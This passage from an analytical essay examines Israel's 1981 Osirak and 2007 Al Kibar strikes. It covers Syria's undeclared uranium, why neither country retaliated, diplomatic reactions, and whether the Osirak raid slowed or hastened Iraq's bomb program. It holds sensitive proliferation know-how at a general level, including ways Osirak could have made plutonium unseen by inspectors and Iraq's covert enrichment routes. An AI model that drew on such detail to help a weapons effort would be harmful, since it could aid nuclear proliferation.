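Earlier press reports described the uranium differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published a week before Grossi's visit, quoted a US official who said the hidden material included yellowcake, and some accounts put the total at 27 tons. The IAEA's figures are more reliable because its inspectors examined the material. The difference matters because yellowcake is several steps short of reactor fuel, and Syria had already completed those steps for 55 tonnes.

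The inspections took place in August 2026, and the uranium was at a site outside Damascus, but some reports also get the date or the place wrong. Associated Press' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026), as Arab News published it, dates the inspections to August 2024 and puts the uranium in the same province as the reactor. The wrong date may come from earlier work in 2024, when the IAEA took samples at three places in Syria connected with the reactor. It found particles of processed natural uranium at one of them.

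### Why the fuel survived

The raid destroyed the reactor and left its fuel supply intact. It is still unclear how much of the fuel was ready in September 2007, because the IAEA has not established when Syria made the rods. But much of it was probably finished or well under way, since Syria had little reason to make fuel for a reactor it no longer had.

Yadlin says that Israel chose to concentrate on the main reactor building because any uranium in Syria would lose its value once the reactor was gone. He was largely right that the reactor was a bottleneck. To get a bomb from natural uranium metal, Syria would have needed another reactor and a reprocessing plant, or a way to enrich the uranium. Syria's 73 tonnes of the metal therefore posed a less direct danger than the weapons-grade uranium that had survived the raid on Osirak. The fuel would still have saved time if Assad had built a second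 reactor of the same kind.

Israel may also have left the fuel plant and the store untouched because it did not know where they were. According to Al Majalla, the location of the plant and the size of the stockpile were still unknown in 2007. American officials had seen no uranium at Al Kibar and no fuel in the reactor. Israel did decide to hit one building and leave Syria's army and government alone, but it is hard to say whether it also decided to leave the other nuclear sites standing.

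The 2026 findings also bear on the weapons judgment that had troubled Hayden. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) reports that the IAEA connected one of the three related sites with "planned reprocessing activities". American analysts had looked for reprocessing and failed to find it, and the connection makes a weapons purpose more likely. But the agency has not said that Syria ever had a working reprocessing plant. Grossi called the reactor very efficient at making material for weapons, but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

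The IAEA's board closed the Syrian case on 9 September with several matters unresolved. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), the British statement to the board, asked for more information about where the uranium had come from. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that nobody had asked the agency to look further into North Korea's role. It also quotes the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, as saying that the new findings did not reveal the full extent of the reprocessing project.

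## Why did neither Iraq nor Syria strike back?

A government that loses a reactor to an air raid may not strike back because it has no effective way to do so, or because it is busy with a more dangerous enemy. It may also conclude that the attacker wanted only to destroy the reactor. If the attack stays secret, the government avoids a public humiliation that could push it into war. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and Iraq and Syria differed on most of them.

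### Iraq's other war

When Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq had been fighting Iran for more than eight months. Attacking Israel would have opened a second front against a far better air force without helping Iraq against Iran.

Iraq also had few ways of reaching Israel. The two countries share no border, so Iraqi bombers would have had to cross Jordan, Syria or Saudi Arabia. On 4 April 1981, two months before the Osirak raid, eight Iranian jets bombed the H-3 airbase in western Iraq. American intelligence concluded that the attack destroyed 27 aircraft and damaged 11. Five of the aircraft hit were long-range bombers that Iraq could have used against Israel. Iraq's Scud missiles had a range of about 300 kilometers, too short to reach Tel Aviv or Haifa even from the Iraqi border.

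Iraq responded in ways that did not risk a war with Israel. Saddam Hussein punished his own officers. He reportedly ordered the execution of the colonel in charge of air defenses in western Iraq and of every officer under him above the rank of major. Iraq also complained to the United Nations, where it had plenty of support, and said it would rebuild the reactor.

It is harder to tell what Saddam thought Israel would do next. Begin had threatened further strikes only against weapons of mass destruction, so Saddam had some reason to think the attack was over. Even if he expected more raids, he lacked the means to stop or answer them. The war with Iran and Iraq's limited ability to strike Israel are enough to explain his restraint, whatever he believed about Israel's aims.

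Iraq did not strike back even though the Osirak raid publicly humiliated Saddam. Israel announced the raid the next day, and Begin praised it in front of the world's press. Fear of humiliation therefore doesn't explain Iraq's restraint. A country can evidently hold back even when the attack on it is public, at least when it is weak and already at war with someone else.

### The missiles fired at Dimona

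Iraq did eventually fire on Israel, during the Gulf War of January and February 1991. It launched about 40 modified Scuds, most of them at Tel Aviv and Haifa. In February it aimed a few at Dimona, the site of Israel's own reactor in the Negev desert, but they did no damage there. Because the target was a reactor, the attack looks like retaliation for the strike on Osirak ten years earlier.

The timing makes it unlikely that Iraq's 1991 missile attacks on Israel were retaliation for Osirak. By 1988 Iraq had extended the range of its Scuds enough to reach Israel, and its war with Iran was over. Yet it did not fire on Israel until January 1991, after an American-led coalition had begun bombing Iraq. Saddam is usually thought to have wanted to draw Israel into the war so that Arab governments might leave the coalition. He also had a more recent reason to choose a nuclear target, since coalition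 aircraft had just bombed Iraq's nuclear site at Tuwaitha.

The 1981 strike may well have influenced Iraq's choice of Dimona as a target, but it was not why Iraq began firing missiles at Israel. The missile campaign suggests that Iraq held back in 1981 more because of its circumstances than because of any settled reluctance to attack Israel.

### Hayden expects war and Dagan does not

Syria was in a much better position to retaliate than Iraq. It bordered Israel, was not fighting another war, and had missiles, some with chemical warheads, that could reach all of Israel. In the spring and summer of 2007, the heads of the CIA and Mossad disagreed about what Assad would do with these missiles. *Ex-CIA director*, an interview with Michael Hayden on the Israeli news site Ynet, gives both men's arguments.

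Hayden's analysts expected a war. Two years earlier, international anger over the murder of Rafic Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister, had forced Assad to pull his army out of Lebanon. Hayden thought Assad "could not stand another embarrassment" and would fight because he was weak and needed to look strong. The CIA also considered him a "serial miscalculator".

Meir Dagan thought Assad would do nothing as long as Israel attacked covertly and did not embarrass him afterward. Assad had always avoided fighting Israel directly. Going to war over the reactor would also reveal that he had built it in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by Dagan's account not even Syria's Russian allies knew it existed.

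Hayden later conceded that Dagan had been right and his own analysts wrong, but he may have conceded too much. The analysts were judging how Assad would respond to an open attack by American stealth bombers, while Dagan's forecast depended on the attack staying secret. Israel's raid was secret, so it confirmed Dagan's forecast without showing how Assad would have reacted to a public attack.

The Israelis did not share Hayden's view that an American attack would be riskier than an Israeli one. According to the Middle East Forum's *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*, Olmert thought Syria was unlikely to retaliate if the United States bombed the reactor, which was one of his reasons for asking Bush to do it.

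Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the Israeli military agreed with Dagan. They advised against cornering him by claiming credit. Staying silent would leave him what security officials called a "zone of denial", Makovsky reports. Assad had also stayed out of Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006, which suggested that he saw value in avoiding a fight.

Israel also prepared for this reading to be wrong. Olmert and Barak amended the cabinet resolution by hand to say that the strike could lead to war. The armed forces had a war plan, and the underground command center where Olmert followed the raid would have served as his bunker. The military later said, in a statement quoted in DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*, that it had withheld news of the strike while preparing for retaliation.

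Syria put its mobile missiles on high alert after the raid, according to leaked American cables, but Assad did not fire them. Olmert later told the American congressman John Boehner that holding back had taken self-discipline. Unlike Iraq in 1981, Syria could have killed many Israelis, but it would almost certainly have lost the war that followed.

Assad may have been more afraid of the United States than of Israel. Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel’s 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear* (2018) reprints an account by Elliott Abrams, the White House official who had favored an Israeli strike. Abrams writes that an Arab diplomat told the Americans Assad was "deeply worried as to what was coming next". Assad had let foreign fighters pass through Damascus airport on their way to kill American soldiers in Iraq, and he expected the United States to punish him. A few weeks later the United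 States invited Syria to its peace conference at Annapolis, and Assad relaxed.

This account is secondhand and comes from one unnamed diplomat, but the fear is plausible, since an American army was in neighboring Iraq. If the account is right, Assad held back in September while he still feared that worse was coming, and felt safe only later. That counts against the idea that he held back because he thought the attackers' aims were limited.

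### The blackout

On the day of the raid, the Syrian state news agency announced that Israeli planes had entered Syrian airspace and dropped munitions in the desert, and that air defenses had driven them off. Israelis told Makovsky that Syria had launched no air-defense missiles. A former Syrian air force major said in 2013 that commanders had ordered the region's air defenses to stand down once they detected the planes.

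Israel said nothing about the raid, and its military censors kept the Israeli press from reporting on it. The Bush administration ordered its officials not to discuss it. Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Rice was still negotiating with North Korea and persuaded Bush to respect Israel's request for silence. Israel briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment publicly, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians.

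Olmert reportedly also sent Assad a message through the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Ynet's *A strike in the desert*, a summary of an investigation by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that Olmert briefed Erdogan straight after the raid and asked him to tell Assad that Israel would not accept a Syrian nuclear plant, but planned no further attack in the near future and wanted peace. Makovsky writes that Olmert briefed Erdogan in London on 23 October, almost seven weeks after the raid. Both accounts could be true if Olmert telephoned Erdogan before they met. But if the message went out only in October, it cannot explain why Assad did not retaliate in September.

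Syrian officials gave conflicting accounts of the raid. The vice president, Farouk al-Sharaa, said that Israel had hit a research center for dry lands, which the center denied. Syria's ambassador to the United Nations insisted that Israel had bombed nothing. About three weeks after the raid, Assad told the BBC that the target had been an empty, unfinished military building. He reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". In 2009 he told *Der Spiegel* that Syria could have retaliated but that this "would have served Israel's purposes".

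The secret was never very well kept. Turkey found the fuel tanks the Israeli aircraft had dropped on its territory and protested. Olmert told his cabinet in October that he had apologized to Erdogan in case Israeli planes had entered Turkish airspace, without admitting that they had. Benjamin Netanyahu, then opposition leader, said on television that he had known about the operation and supported it. A month after the raid, the censors let the Israeli press report that Israel had struck something in Syria, but according to Ynet the target "remained vague".

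By April 2008 the CIA had concluded that Assad would not go to war. Hayden wanted Congress to know about North Korea's role before the United States signed a new agreement with it, so the agency published its evidence over fierce Israeli objections. American officials publicly described the reactor and said that Israel had bombed it. Assad again denied that the reactor had existed, asking why anyone would build a nuclear site in open desert without air defenses, and again did not retaliate.

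Silence may have been essential for only the first few weeks. Abrams takes this view, arguing that Syria became less likely to acknowledge the attack and fight back with every day that passed. Or Assad may never have intended to fight, in which case the blackout made less difference than its designers believed. His restraint after the disclosure fits both explanations, since few leaders start a war over a seven-month-old raid that they have already called unimportant.

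Assad also held back after snipers killed General Suleiman, a member of his inner circle who had reportedly run the reactor project. The killing took place in August 2008 at Suleiman's weekend house on the coast at Tartus. Makovsky attributes it to Mossad and Israeli naval commandos, but Israel has never acknowledged it.

Israel confirmed the 2007 raid on 21 March 2018. Officials said they had kept quiet to let Assad save face so soon after the 2006 war, according to JNS's *Israel officially confirms its 2007 airstrike destroying Syrian nuclear reactor*. A former aide to Olmert, quoted in The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic*, said the prime minister had also feared for Israel's military ties with Turkey. And he did not want one easy success in Syria to convince Israelis that they could do the same in Iran, a much bigger and more distant opponent.

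Confirming the strike carried little risk for Israel by then. Assad had spent seven years fighting a civil war, during which Israel had bombed other targets in Syria. On the day of the announcement, the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* reported that the Syrian government had said nothing and was unlikely to.

### How enemies come to share a secret

Governments at odds with each other have kept this kind of secret before. In the Korean War, a case the political scientist Austin Carson studied in *Secret wars*, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft guns against American aircraft. American intelligence soon detected the Soviet pilots, but the American government kept the secret. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, it did so until officials declassified the documents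 about half a century later.

Carson argues that neither side wanted a bigger war and that secrecy helped them avoid one in two ways. It kept the news from people at home who would have demanded a harsher response. It also showed the other side that a government wanted to keep the fighting limited, since one that wanted a wider war would have less reason to hide its actions. Secrecy can work this way even if both governments and much of the world know the truth, as long as neither government officially admits it.

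In Syria, Assad had hidden the reactor from nearly all of his own commanders. When the chief of staff, Ali Habib, heard that Israel had bombed a site, he thought the Israelis had hit the wrong place. Generals who didn't know about the reactor couldn't press Assad to retaliate for its loss. Andrew Tabler, an American analyst who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that nobody there believed Israel had carried out the raid.

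By staying silent, Olmert also gave Assad some evidence that he did not want a fight, since he was deeply unpopular after the 2006 war and could have used a public victory. His approval rating rose from 25 to 35 percent anyway, according to an Israeli poll, so keeping quiet hurt him less than he might have feared.

H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of scholarly reviews, includes criticism of Carson's theory. John Schuessler counts 12 of Carson's 16 interventions as fitting the theory but finds a central tension in it. If a wider war would be so disastrous for everyone, it is odd that hawks have so much influence and that enemies find it so hard to reassure each other. Dan Reiter asks why a denial that nobody believes should matter at all. He also points out that a government can hide an intervention only if a small one is enough, and China could not have saved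 North Korea in 1950 with a force small enough to conceal.

Carson wrote about outside powers joining other people's wars, so a raid by one country on another is a slightly different case. But Reiter's point about size applies directly. The raid on Al Kibar took a handful of aircraft one night, so it was possible to deny, as a week-long campaign would not have been.

The site also made the attack easier to deny. It was in a remote desert canyon, and the people most likely to have seen the attack were workers on a secret project and nearby villagers. Most importantly, Assad had his own reason to hide the target, because admitting what Israel had bombed would have meant admitting that he had broken a treaty. Bush thought Assad's silence showed that he had something to hide, and wrote in his memoir that if the building had been an innocent research lab, Assad would have been "screaming at the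 Israelis" at the United Nations.

Iraq and Israel could hardly have kept the Osirak strike quiet. The reactor stood close to Baghdad, many foreign technicians worked at the site, and one of them died in the attack. Iraq had bought the reactor openly and placed it under inspection, so it had nothing to hide and good reason to complain. Even if Israel had never claimed the raid, Iraq could have accused Israel and had the support of most of the world.

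### Outcry in 1981 and quiet in 2007

Most of the world did take Iraq's side. Some 40 speakers criticized Israel in the Security Council before the vote on Resolution 487. In the resolution, the Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, urged Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspection, and recognized Iraq's right to "appropriate redress". In November the General Assembly condemned Israel by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel, but an attempt to expel it from the agency failed.

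The United States voted for Resolution 487 after making sure that it contained no sanctions. It also delayed the delivery of four F-16s to Israel by about two months. The Osirak raid therefore seriously hurt Israel's reputation but did it little other harm.

Begin's claim of self-defense persuaded few governments. The traditional rule comes from the Caroline case, an 1837 dispute between the United States and Britain. It permits a country to use force first only if an attack is imminent and nothing else can prevent it. Osirak had not started up, and inspectors had found no violation there. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "Armed attack in such circumstances cannot be justified."

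By the same rule, the raid on Al Kibar was no easier to defend. Spector and Cohen note in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* (summer 2008) that Syria was still some way from producing material for a bomb. Israel had tried diplomacy for years before it bombed Osirak, but in 2007 it never took its evidence to the IAEA or the Security Council. If governments had judged the two raids on the law alone, they should have objected to the second at least as strongly as to the first.

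Few foreign governments objected to the raid on Al Kibar. No Arab government other than Syria commented, and an Egyptian weekly wrote of the "synchronized silence of the Arab world". Syria complained to the UN secretary-general that Israel had violated its airspace but did not ask the Security Council to meet. North Korea was the only foreign government to condemn the raid strongly, which drew attention to its connection with Syria.

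The silence continued after the CIA published its evidence on 24 April 2008. The next day, the Security Council discussed the spread of weapons of mass destruction without mentioning the reactor or the raid. Syria itself did not bring up the attack at a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting that began in Geneva on 28 April. Some criticism came eventually, including a condemnation by the Non-Aligned Movement in 2012, but by then it had no practical effect.

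Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, explained in June 2008 that governments in the region had said little because nobody had given them reliable information. That could explain their reticence in the first seven months, but not after the CIA's briefing. Spector and Cohen give further reasons. Syria was isolated and close to Iran, so it attracted less sympathy than Iraq had. It had secretly built a reactor designed to make plutonium. Iran was also defying two Security Council resolutions about its own nuclear work, and governments could see that the usual methods of enforcement were not working.

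Spector and Cohen cautiously infer that governments were becoming more tolerant of preventive attacks on secret nuclear sites, but they acknowledge that silence is "a convenient, noncommittal reaction" and did not amount to permission to bomb Iran. Egypt and Jordan kept quiet at Israel's request. A government that stays silent as a favor to Israel, or because it is glad to see Syria lose a reactor, may not have changed its view of the law.

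Spector and Cohen worried that governments seemed to be losing confidence in the enforcement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they suggested that military action could sometimes support the treaty. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, objected more directly, saying that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification". Under the inspection system, a government with evidence of a secret reactor is expected to take it to the IAEA, which can then investigate. Neither Israel nor the United States did so before the bombing. For about six months afterward, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the agency investigated without significant cooperation from either. By the time its inspectors reached the site, Syria had buried the reactor's remains.

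Israel bypassed the IAEA because Iran had shown how a government could delay inspectors for years, and Olmert feared that Assad would do the same. But inspectors who learn of secret reactors only after someone has bombed them will have few successes to show, which gives the next government even less reason to trust them. Spector and Cohen wanted the IAEA and the Security Council to restore confidence in the system by dealing firmly with Iran.

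### How much the choice of target explains

Israel bombed one nuclear site in each country and neither retaliated, but two cases with the same outcome can't establish that a narrow attack prevents retaliation. Both countries were militarily weaker than Israel and faced other dangers, and secrecy also protected Assad.

Israel's choice of target probably had little effect on whether Iraq struck back in 1981. If Israel had also bombed a few Iraqi airfields, Saddam would have been angrier and more alarmed, but he would still have been at war with Iran and unable to do much to Israel.

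Narrow targeting mattered more in 2007, because Syria had the means to retaliate. Israel had spared his army and government, so Assad still had a great deal to lose by firing his missiles. Narrow targeting and secrecy were not really separate causes of Syria's restraint, because Assad could deny the attack only while it was confined to a remote building that he was already hiding. Had Israel bombed airfields around Damascus that night, thousands of people would have seen the explosions, and Assad could not have told them that nothing much had happened.

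A better test would be a narrow, publicly announced attack on a country able to hit back. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 met only part of that description, because it went far beyond one site. Iran answered with hundreds of missiles, but that can't show whether it would have tolerated losing a single building.

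## Did the Osirak strike slow Iraq's bomb program or speed it up?

Iraq did not strike back at Israel in 1981, but by September of that year Saddam Hussein had told his scientists to build a bomb in secret. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were shocked at how far the work had gone. Israeli leaders say the raid kept Saddam from having nuclear weapons by then, while many scholars think it brought him closer to them. They disagree partly about what Osirak could have produced and partly about what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed it.

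### Ambition without much organization

Saddam wanted nuclear weapons years before the raid. Reiter records that in September 1975 he publicly called the deal with France a first real step toward "an Arab atomic weapon". *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program* (Brands, 2011) describes a private meeting on 27 March 1979 at which Saddam told senior Baath Party officials that Iraq would get a bomb from "our Soviet friends" and use it to cancel out Israel's nuclear threats. He said Iraq could then fight a long conventional war to win back the land that Arab states had lost in 1967.

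Drawing on Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003, Brands and Palkki (2011) conclude in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* that Saddam wanted a bomb mainly for offensive purposes, though he also expected it to make Iraq more secure. The raid therefore can't have given him the idea of seeking one. But he hoped to get the bomb from Moscow, so he was evidently not relying on his own scientists.

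Those scientists disagree about how serious the work was before 1981. Khidhir Hamza, who later defected to the United States, wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered them to break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a weapon. Ynet reports that Imad Khadduri, another nuclear scientist, told the BBC that before the raid "we were only dabbling" with some calculations.

Other evidence is closer to Khadduri's account. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who interviewed Jafar and other scientists after 2003, found that the program was in "drift" just before the raid. In a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, she calls Iraq's pursuit of a weapon "both directionless and disorganized". It lacked steady political direction and large facilities that inspectors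 could not see. The CIA's 1983 assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, also described Iraq's nuclear work just before the raid as rudimentary and well behind Pakistan's.

Even Hamza, who tends to make the program sound formidable, told CNN (2003) that it began modestly. He said that Iraq had three nuclear physicists when it asked France for a large reactor, and that the French laughed. The Iraqis expected a weapon to take 20 or 30 years and planned to use the project to develop the country's science in the meantime.

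### How much plutonium Osirak could have made

Osirak's fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, so it contained little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. To make a useful amount of plutonium, Iraq would have had to add natural or depleted uranium to the reactor. According to Reiter, operators could have replaced some parts of the core with 15 to 20 uranium elements. They could also have surrounded the core with a blanket of uranium or, less efficiently, placed uranium in a hall beneath the reactor.

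Estimates of the yield differ more than twentyfold. The highest figure in the table below comes from the testimony of Roger Richter, the former IAEA inspector, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). The third column shows how long it would take to produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb, at each rate.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg | Source |
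|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, using spare positions in the core | about 1 kg | 8 years | *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* |
| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years | Reiter |
| France | about 4 kg | 2 years | Reiter |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year | Reiter |
| CIA, with a blanket around the core | up to 10 kg | about 10 months | *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* |
| Richter | 17 to 24 kg | 4 to 6 months | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |

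The US Congressional Research Service was more skeptical than any of these. Shortly after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Much of the disagreement is about how Iraq would have made the plutonium. The CIA's estimate rises tenfold if Iraq builds a uranium blanket around the reactor core, but the CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could do so without the IAEA or the French noticing. A reactor with a blanket would also need about six loads of fuel instead of the usual three or four, and France would have had to supply them. The high estimates therefore describe what the reactor could produce without outside monitoring.

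The Iraqi estimate of 2 kilograms deserves some weight because the people who made it hoped to use the plutonium, but it may still have been too high. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge project, doubted that Osirak could produce bomb material quickly. He also recalled that the aluminum pipes leading to the reactor had flaws that would have cost about $25 million to repair.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

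Richter thought Iraq could have made plutonium without the IAEA finding out. He told the senators that inspectors checked only the material a country had declared. Iraq had bought 100 tons of yellowcake from Portugal, and safeguards did not cover uranium in that form. The Italian laboratories at Tuwaitha, also outside safeguards, could have turned the yellowcake into metal. Iraq could then have irradiated the metal in Osirak and emptied the reactor within days, before the next inspection. Richter expected an inspection only about every four months, and no cameras. Iraq could also reject inspectors by nationality, and since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian citizens had inspected its sites.

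Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, replied that Richter had never inspected Osirak, which was true but did not address his argument. An appendix to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings contains a better answer. It appears under the IAEA's name, though it reads as if a US government body wrote it. It supports Richter's claim that the existing checks could not have detected secret plutonium production in a working reactor. But Osirak was not yet working, and the agency was planning further measures, possibly including cameras.

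The appendix also corrects Richter on the number of inspections. The IAEA could spend up to 50 person-days a year at each French reactor and make some visits unannounced. The treaty would have required Iraq to declare the Italian laboratories as soon as it brought nuclear material into them. France could also stop sending fuel at any time.

Herbert Kouts, who ran the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research center, partly agreed with each side. He told the senators that Iraq could make enough material for a bomb in about a year and put it into usable form in perhaps another year. He also doubted that the IAEA would catch this through its bookkeeping. But he said uranium around the core might give off as much as a tenth of the reactor's heat and would need its own cooling system, which visitors would very likely see. Moving the uranium afterward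 would take heavy, shielded containers. Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at the same laboratory, argued that Iraq could not extract plutonium without the knowledge of the foreign technicians who worked at the reactor and near the Italian laboratories.

Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the damaged reactor in 1982, went further and said French engineers had "explicitly designed" Osirak "to be unsuitable for making bombs". Decades later he challenged any scientist to show how Iraq could have made a bomb there. Wilson overstates the case, because Iraq's own scientists, the CIA and Kouts all thought the reactor could make some plutonium. But France had taken precautions that Israel may not have known about. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an introduction by the National Security Archive, says French officials told Washington about secret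 technical measures. One was to irradiate the fuel in advance, which would have made it much harder to handle and divert.

Hamza's testimony on this point has changed. In 1998 he and David Albright, a former weapons inspector, wrote that the Iraqis had expected to fool the inspectors. On CNN in 2003 he said that it was "difficult for us to cheat using that reactor", because the French were there, and that the reactor would have made much less plutonium than Israel feared. The later statement is more persuasive, because he supported an American invasion of Iraq in the same interview and so had a strong reason to make the old program sound dangerous.

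Iraq would probably not have got enough plutonium for a bomb out of Osirak unnoticed. Khadduri argues that if Iraq had instead expelled the foreigners and run the reactor openly for weapons, the attempt would have ended almost at once, because France supplied fuel in such small amounts. Iraq would also have lost its French technicians and warned Israel of what it was doing.

### A program built to stay hidden

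Saddam brought Jafar back to work in September 1981 and later put him in charge of the nuclear program. According to Jafar, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, and that from that day its goal was to build a nuclear weapon in secret.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that leaving would look like an admission, so it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". IAEA inspectors could keep visiting Tuwaitha and confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the real work went on elsewhere. Reiter cites an account that the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, hide heat from reconnaissance, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair.

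The deception worked. In June 1983, almost two years after Jafar's return, the CIA wrote that it could "still see no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". The agency had noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but it thought Iraq's best chance of making bomb material was still a reactor, which would have to come from abroad. It also thought Iraq could not make enough material before the 1990s without much more foreign help.

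Iraq had meanwhile turned to enriching uranium. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, compares its approach to the Manhattan Project, which tried several methods at once in case some failed. One method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. Another was the gas centrifuge, which became Iraq's main hope.

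Enrichment suited a government afraid of another air raid. The machines could go into ordinary-looking buildings at several sites, and Iraq did not have to ask France for a reactor core or let French technicians watch. But enrichment was much harder than making plutonium in a reactor someone else had built. Iraqi engineers had to build and run very precise equipment, and Iraq had to import much of the technology.

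Progress was slow, and Fields describes the program as fitful between 1981 and 1987, with scientific and organizational problems. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the Duelfer Report, the official American report on Iraq's weapons written after the 2003 invasion, dates the secret enrichment effort to the mid-1980s. This suggests that large-scale work began some time after Saddam made his decision in September 1981.

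Some of the effort went to waste. In 1985 Iraq began Project 182, a plan for a secret heavy-water reactor that would use pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from Osirak. Iraq abandoned the project around 1988, apparently because electromagnetic separation needed the resources, and the reactor never got beyond what the IAEA called "theoretical studies". The war with Iran also left less money for nuclear research. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* refers to the program's "gross inefficiencies".

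### Where the staff and money figures come from

Many accounts of the raid say Iraq's program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (Scoblete 2012) quotes these figures from Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, who took them from Reiter. Reiter cites Jafar's memoir and Hamza's 2003 appearance on CNN.

Hamza did give all four numbers on that program, but they measure different things. The 400 were "scientists and technologists". The $400 million seems to be what Iraq had already spent on the French reactor and the Italian plants, which would make it the cost of imported equipment rather than a weapons program's budget. The $10 billion was investment in secret uranium enrichment, and Hamza did not say over how many years. Dividing the $10 billion by the $400 million therefore does not show how much faster Iraq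 was spending on weapons.

Hamza is also a disputed witness. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar". Albright, his former co-author, came to think Hamza exaggerated his experiences, though the former CIA director James Woolsey defended him. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes a lower figure from the journalist Bob Woodward, who wrote that 5,000 people worked on a program code-named PC3.

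The program certainly grew a great deal. Khadduri, who disagreed with Hamza on much else, said the scientists went ahead at full speed after the raid with "unlimited resources". Iraq was fighting an expensive war, so that can't be literally true, but it suggests that nuclear work had become a priority. The safest conclusion is that the program's staff grew from hundreds to thousands, and that nobody has published a reliable comparison of the budgets.

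### One centrifuge and a crash program

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 of them. Jafar expected the plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Albright, who also counts the electromagnetic program, estimates that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

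Saddam wanted a bomb sooner, so after the invasion he ordered a crash program to make a single weapon from reactor fuel that Iraq already had. About 50 centrifuges would enrich some 14 kilograms of uranium from 80 percent to 93 percent. The scientists would then add the 12 kilograms of weapons-grade fuel that France had delivered in 1980 and that had survived the Israeli raid.

Some UN inspectors later thought the crash program could have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter thinks it was further away, because Iraq had not built the centrifuges or mastered the uranium gas they run on. Its designers also had to perfect the explosive lenses that would compress the core and the initiator that would start the chain reaction. *Revisiting Osirak* still describes Iraq in 1991 as "on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability". Both Reiter's description and this one are fair, since Iraq had assembled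 most of what it needed but had not yet made it work.

The Gulf War stopped the program, but only partly through bombing. American aircraft badly damaged Tuwaitha in 1991. According to MEMRI's *Former Iraqi Nuclear Agency Official Dr. Alaa Al-Tamimi* (2024), a summary of a television interview, Al-Tamimi said the coalition did not target the secret program because it lacked intelligence about it. After losing the war, Iraq had to admit UN inspectors, who found the secret program and dismantled it. Inspections and sanctions then kept Saddam from restarting it.

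### More secret, better funded, or closer?

Critics of the raid often fail to distinguish between three claims: that it made Iraq's program more secret, that it increased the program's resources, and that it brought Iraq closer to a bomb. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and the first two could be true even if the third is false. A government can hide a program, spend far more on it and still take longer to build a bomb, because hiding the program means using a more difficult technology.

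The best-supported claim is that the raid made Iraq's program more secret. Iraq's main route to a bomb shifted from a French reactor under inspection to plants that no inspector had visited, and Jafar, Khadduri and the Duelfer Report all connect this change to the raid. It was also the raid's most harmful result, because the world lost sight of the program for a decade.

There is also good evidence that resources grew, but weaker evidence that the raid was the only cause. Saddam freed Jafar and gave the order soon after the raid, and Khadduri says the scientists expected such an order once Israel had attacked. But Iraq was also fighting Iran, whose revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in a bomb, so some of the later spending might have come anyway.

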